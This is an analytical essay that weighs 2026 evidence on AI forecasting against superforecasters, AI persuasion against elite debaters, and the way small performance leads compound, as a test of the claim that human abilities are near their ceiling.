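Ordinary forecasters were not near the ceiling. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

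### Superforecasters against machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the benchmark behind those scores. In July 2026 it announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Over all the questions, though, its accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.41), and the Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

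The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute has to extrapolate to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. It also objects that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams consistently beat individuals in the research it cites. It thinks some AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier analysis by the Institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection about teams matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions teams. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

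In each of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Metaculus compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best bots on a shared set of questions. The humans were ahead every time, and their lead was statistically significant in three quarters. These contests come closest to the terms of the prediction, but the latest is more than a year old.

AI systems have since done much better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Metaculus's own simple bot finished 33rd in the spring 2026 cup. In the next cup, which ended in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth. This is good evidence that they can now compete with the best individual entrants. But the human prize money came to only $5,000, so professionals had little reason to spend weeks on it, and nobody assembled a human team to compete against the AI systems. Telling the Future,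 whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

The prediction about forecasting has therefore survived so far. But equal scores don't show that people are near the limit, because a system that is still improving will match people shortly before it passes them. In October 2025, a straight-line extrapolation from ForecastBench put parity at around November 2026, and the Institute announced parity in July. If superforecasters are close to the limit, AI scores should level off soon after reaching theirs. If AI scores instead keep improving at the same rate on new questions, the limit must be further away.

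*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This looks like a limit, and perhaps the prices were already about as good as the evidence allowed. But a forecaster who mostly copies the price will also score about as well as the price, even if someone who thought independently could do better.

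Success on these questions also may not carry over to more useful ones, such as what will happen if someone adopts a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts still thought the systems were weaker than top superforecasters.

### Changing people's minds

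The case that people are near the ceiling is much weaker for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

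The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
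| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first four rows, the AI's average shift was about 12.9 points, 1.5 times what the debaters achieved. Before the coached round, 43 debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect reached the AI's average.

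The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and made it write messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across groups, persuasion correlated strongly with the number of claims and less strongly with the number of accurate ones. Speed and length seem to explain the AI's lead in these conversations, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas.

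In the fourth experiment, participants talked to the AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Neither result tests the prediction directly. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The human persuaders also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, a simple tool that might have helped them keep up. Still, the results are evidence against the idea behind the prediction, that persuaders are close to the limit of what anyone could do. If debaters had been near that limit in these conversations, the AI couldn't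 have moved opinions so much further.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, says both predictions are already failing, citing suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These deaths are terrible, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a trained person would have had less influence.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which predates these results, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society rather than any specific impact. On that view, the thesis could hold even if their prediction about persuasion failed. But that failure would weaken their claim about human abilities, on which they based the prediction.

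The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

### Why these contests don't measure compute

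AI forecasters differ from people in many ways besides how much they compute. Some companies give them data from behind paywalls or combine models from several developers. Companies can also rerun past questions with the outcome hidden, changing the instructions each time, whereas a person can't forget how an election turned out. According to Telling the Future, an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled forecaster a week.

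In a survey of Metaculus bot makers, winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. This is weak evidence that more computing helps, because the winning bots also used the extra calls for research and checking, and their makers may have been better at building bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a separate live test, one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when it couldn't search for information, evidently because much of its skill came from what it could look up.

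The persuasion experiment's comparison with a slowed-down AI is cleaner because the models were otherwise the same. But the experiment varied how much the AI could say and how quickly, not how much it could think. To measure returns to compute, we need to compare one system at several compute budgets, as researchers have done with chess programs.

People can use these systems too. The same review cites an experiment in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. If such an assistant counts as a "simple automated tool", the human side of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison improves as AI improves.

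### Small leads over many steps

Even a small lead matters if the task is long enough. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 37% of the time. With 99.9% reliability, the figure is 90%. More generally, if an agent gets each step right with probability *q* and its mistakes are independent, it can complete

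$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

steps before its chance of success falls to a half.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of the rate in the row above, so the number of steps is about ten times as large. The same gain in percentage points adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 624 steps, while going from 60% to 60.9% adds about 0.04 of a step.

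Sinha and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, arguing that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They also found that models make more mistakes when they can see their earlier ones, so a model's reliability on a single step may overstate how long a task it can complete.

Repairing mistakes also changes the calculation. A person who gets 99% of steps right, then notices and fixes nine-tenths of her mistakes, also completes the project 90% of the time. She does as well as her rival, who makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, if he never checks his work. Long projects usually include reviews and tests for this reason, so the table applies best where a mistake is hard to spot or impossible to undo.

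A small lead also compounds little when most of the remaining error is unavoidable. Suppose a person fails at 1.1% of steps, and bad luck that nobody could avoid accounts for 1 percentage point of that. An agent that made no avoidable mistakes would raise the chance of completing 100 steps only from 33% to 37%. If forecasters are as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor think, a slightly better forecaster would gain little even over a long chain of forecasts.

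### Contests that reward the better side

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern compares the world chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, with Komodo, the best program in 2016, which was rated about 3358. By the usual formula, Komodo would score 94% against him in a single game. If we treat every game as a win or a loss, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The exact figures are doubtful because the ratings come from separate pools of human and computer players and many chess games end in draws, but even a much smaller advantage in single games grows over a match.

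| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |

A slightly better player is only slightly more likely to win a single contest in which luck plays a large part, but the luck averages out over many contests.

In betting markets, a small lead can compound over thousands of bets. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a bettor knows the real chance is 52%. If she stakes 4% of her money on each such ticket, she will typically have about 2.2 times as much after a thousand bets, ignoring fees. Someone whose estimates are only as good as the market's gains nothing. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. With the advantage and stakes in my example, that would typically take more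 than 13,000 bets, so he must have had a larger advantage, taken bigger risks or been lucky. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people who lose their money get less attention.

A small saving can have a large effect on profit. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are a few percent of revenue. If a company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third. It keeps the extra profit only until its rivals make the same saving and lower their prices. The benefit of an AI's lead in persuasion could disappear in the same way if both sides of a campaign used similar systems.

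### Hard problems and the rest of the world

Gwern uses these examples against a broader argument, a version of which he attributes to the technologist Ramez Naam. Many important problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, are intractable. The argument is that an AI faces the same mathematical limits as people, so it can solve only slightly larger problems than people can, gains only slightly more from solving them, and has little effect on the world.

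Each step of this argument is open to question. Intractability concerns a problem's hardest cases, and a good approximation is often enough. It also doesn't determine how fast a particular machine works, so two agents can face the same limit and still differ a thousandfold in what they can do. An agent can buy more hardware, and its owner can make copies of the agent. As the chess match and the shipping company show, being slightly better can be worth much more than a slight gain.

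Gwern's point about approximation also limits what more computing power can gain, because a good approximation leaves little room for improvement. Despite the problem's difficulty, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, so a more powerful computer could barely shorten it. A shipping company with software that good would have to look for further savings elsewhere, perhaps by moving its warehouses.

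Gwern also points out that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats but have changed the planet far more than 113 times as much. So even if each extra neuron adds less than the last, the consequences can be enormous. The comparison is weak evidence about computing power alone, because people also have language, hands and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, though Gwern notes that their large bodies use up many of them.

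A better reply to Gwern is that many real tasks depend on information, experiments or other people, which thinking can't replace. For example, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. More than 200 viruses cause colds. Even a faster thinker would have to find treatments that work against them, run large clinical trials and wait for the results, get approval, and persuade people to use a nasal spray for a mild illness.

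Persuasion has similar limits. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. A campaign with half the effect per person but ten times the audience has five times the total effect. Outside a paid survey, few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

These bottlenecks limit the benefit of thinking faster more than the benefit of choosing better. Suppose a drug project involves one year of thinking and nine years of trials. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster saves just under a year. But if one candidate drug in ten works and researchers test them one at a time, they need ten trials on average to find one that works. If better reasoning from the same data raised the success rate to one in five, they would need only five. The agent can raise the rate only if the data contain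 evidence about which drugs will work that the researchers have missed.
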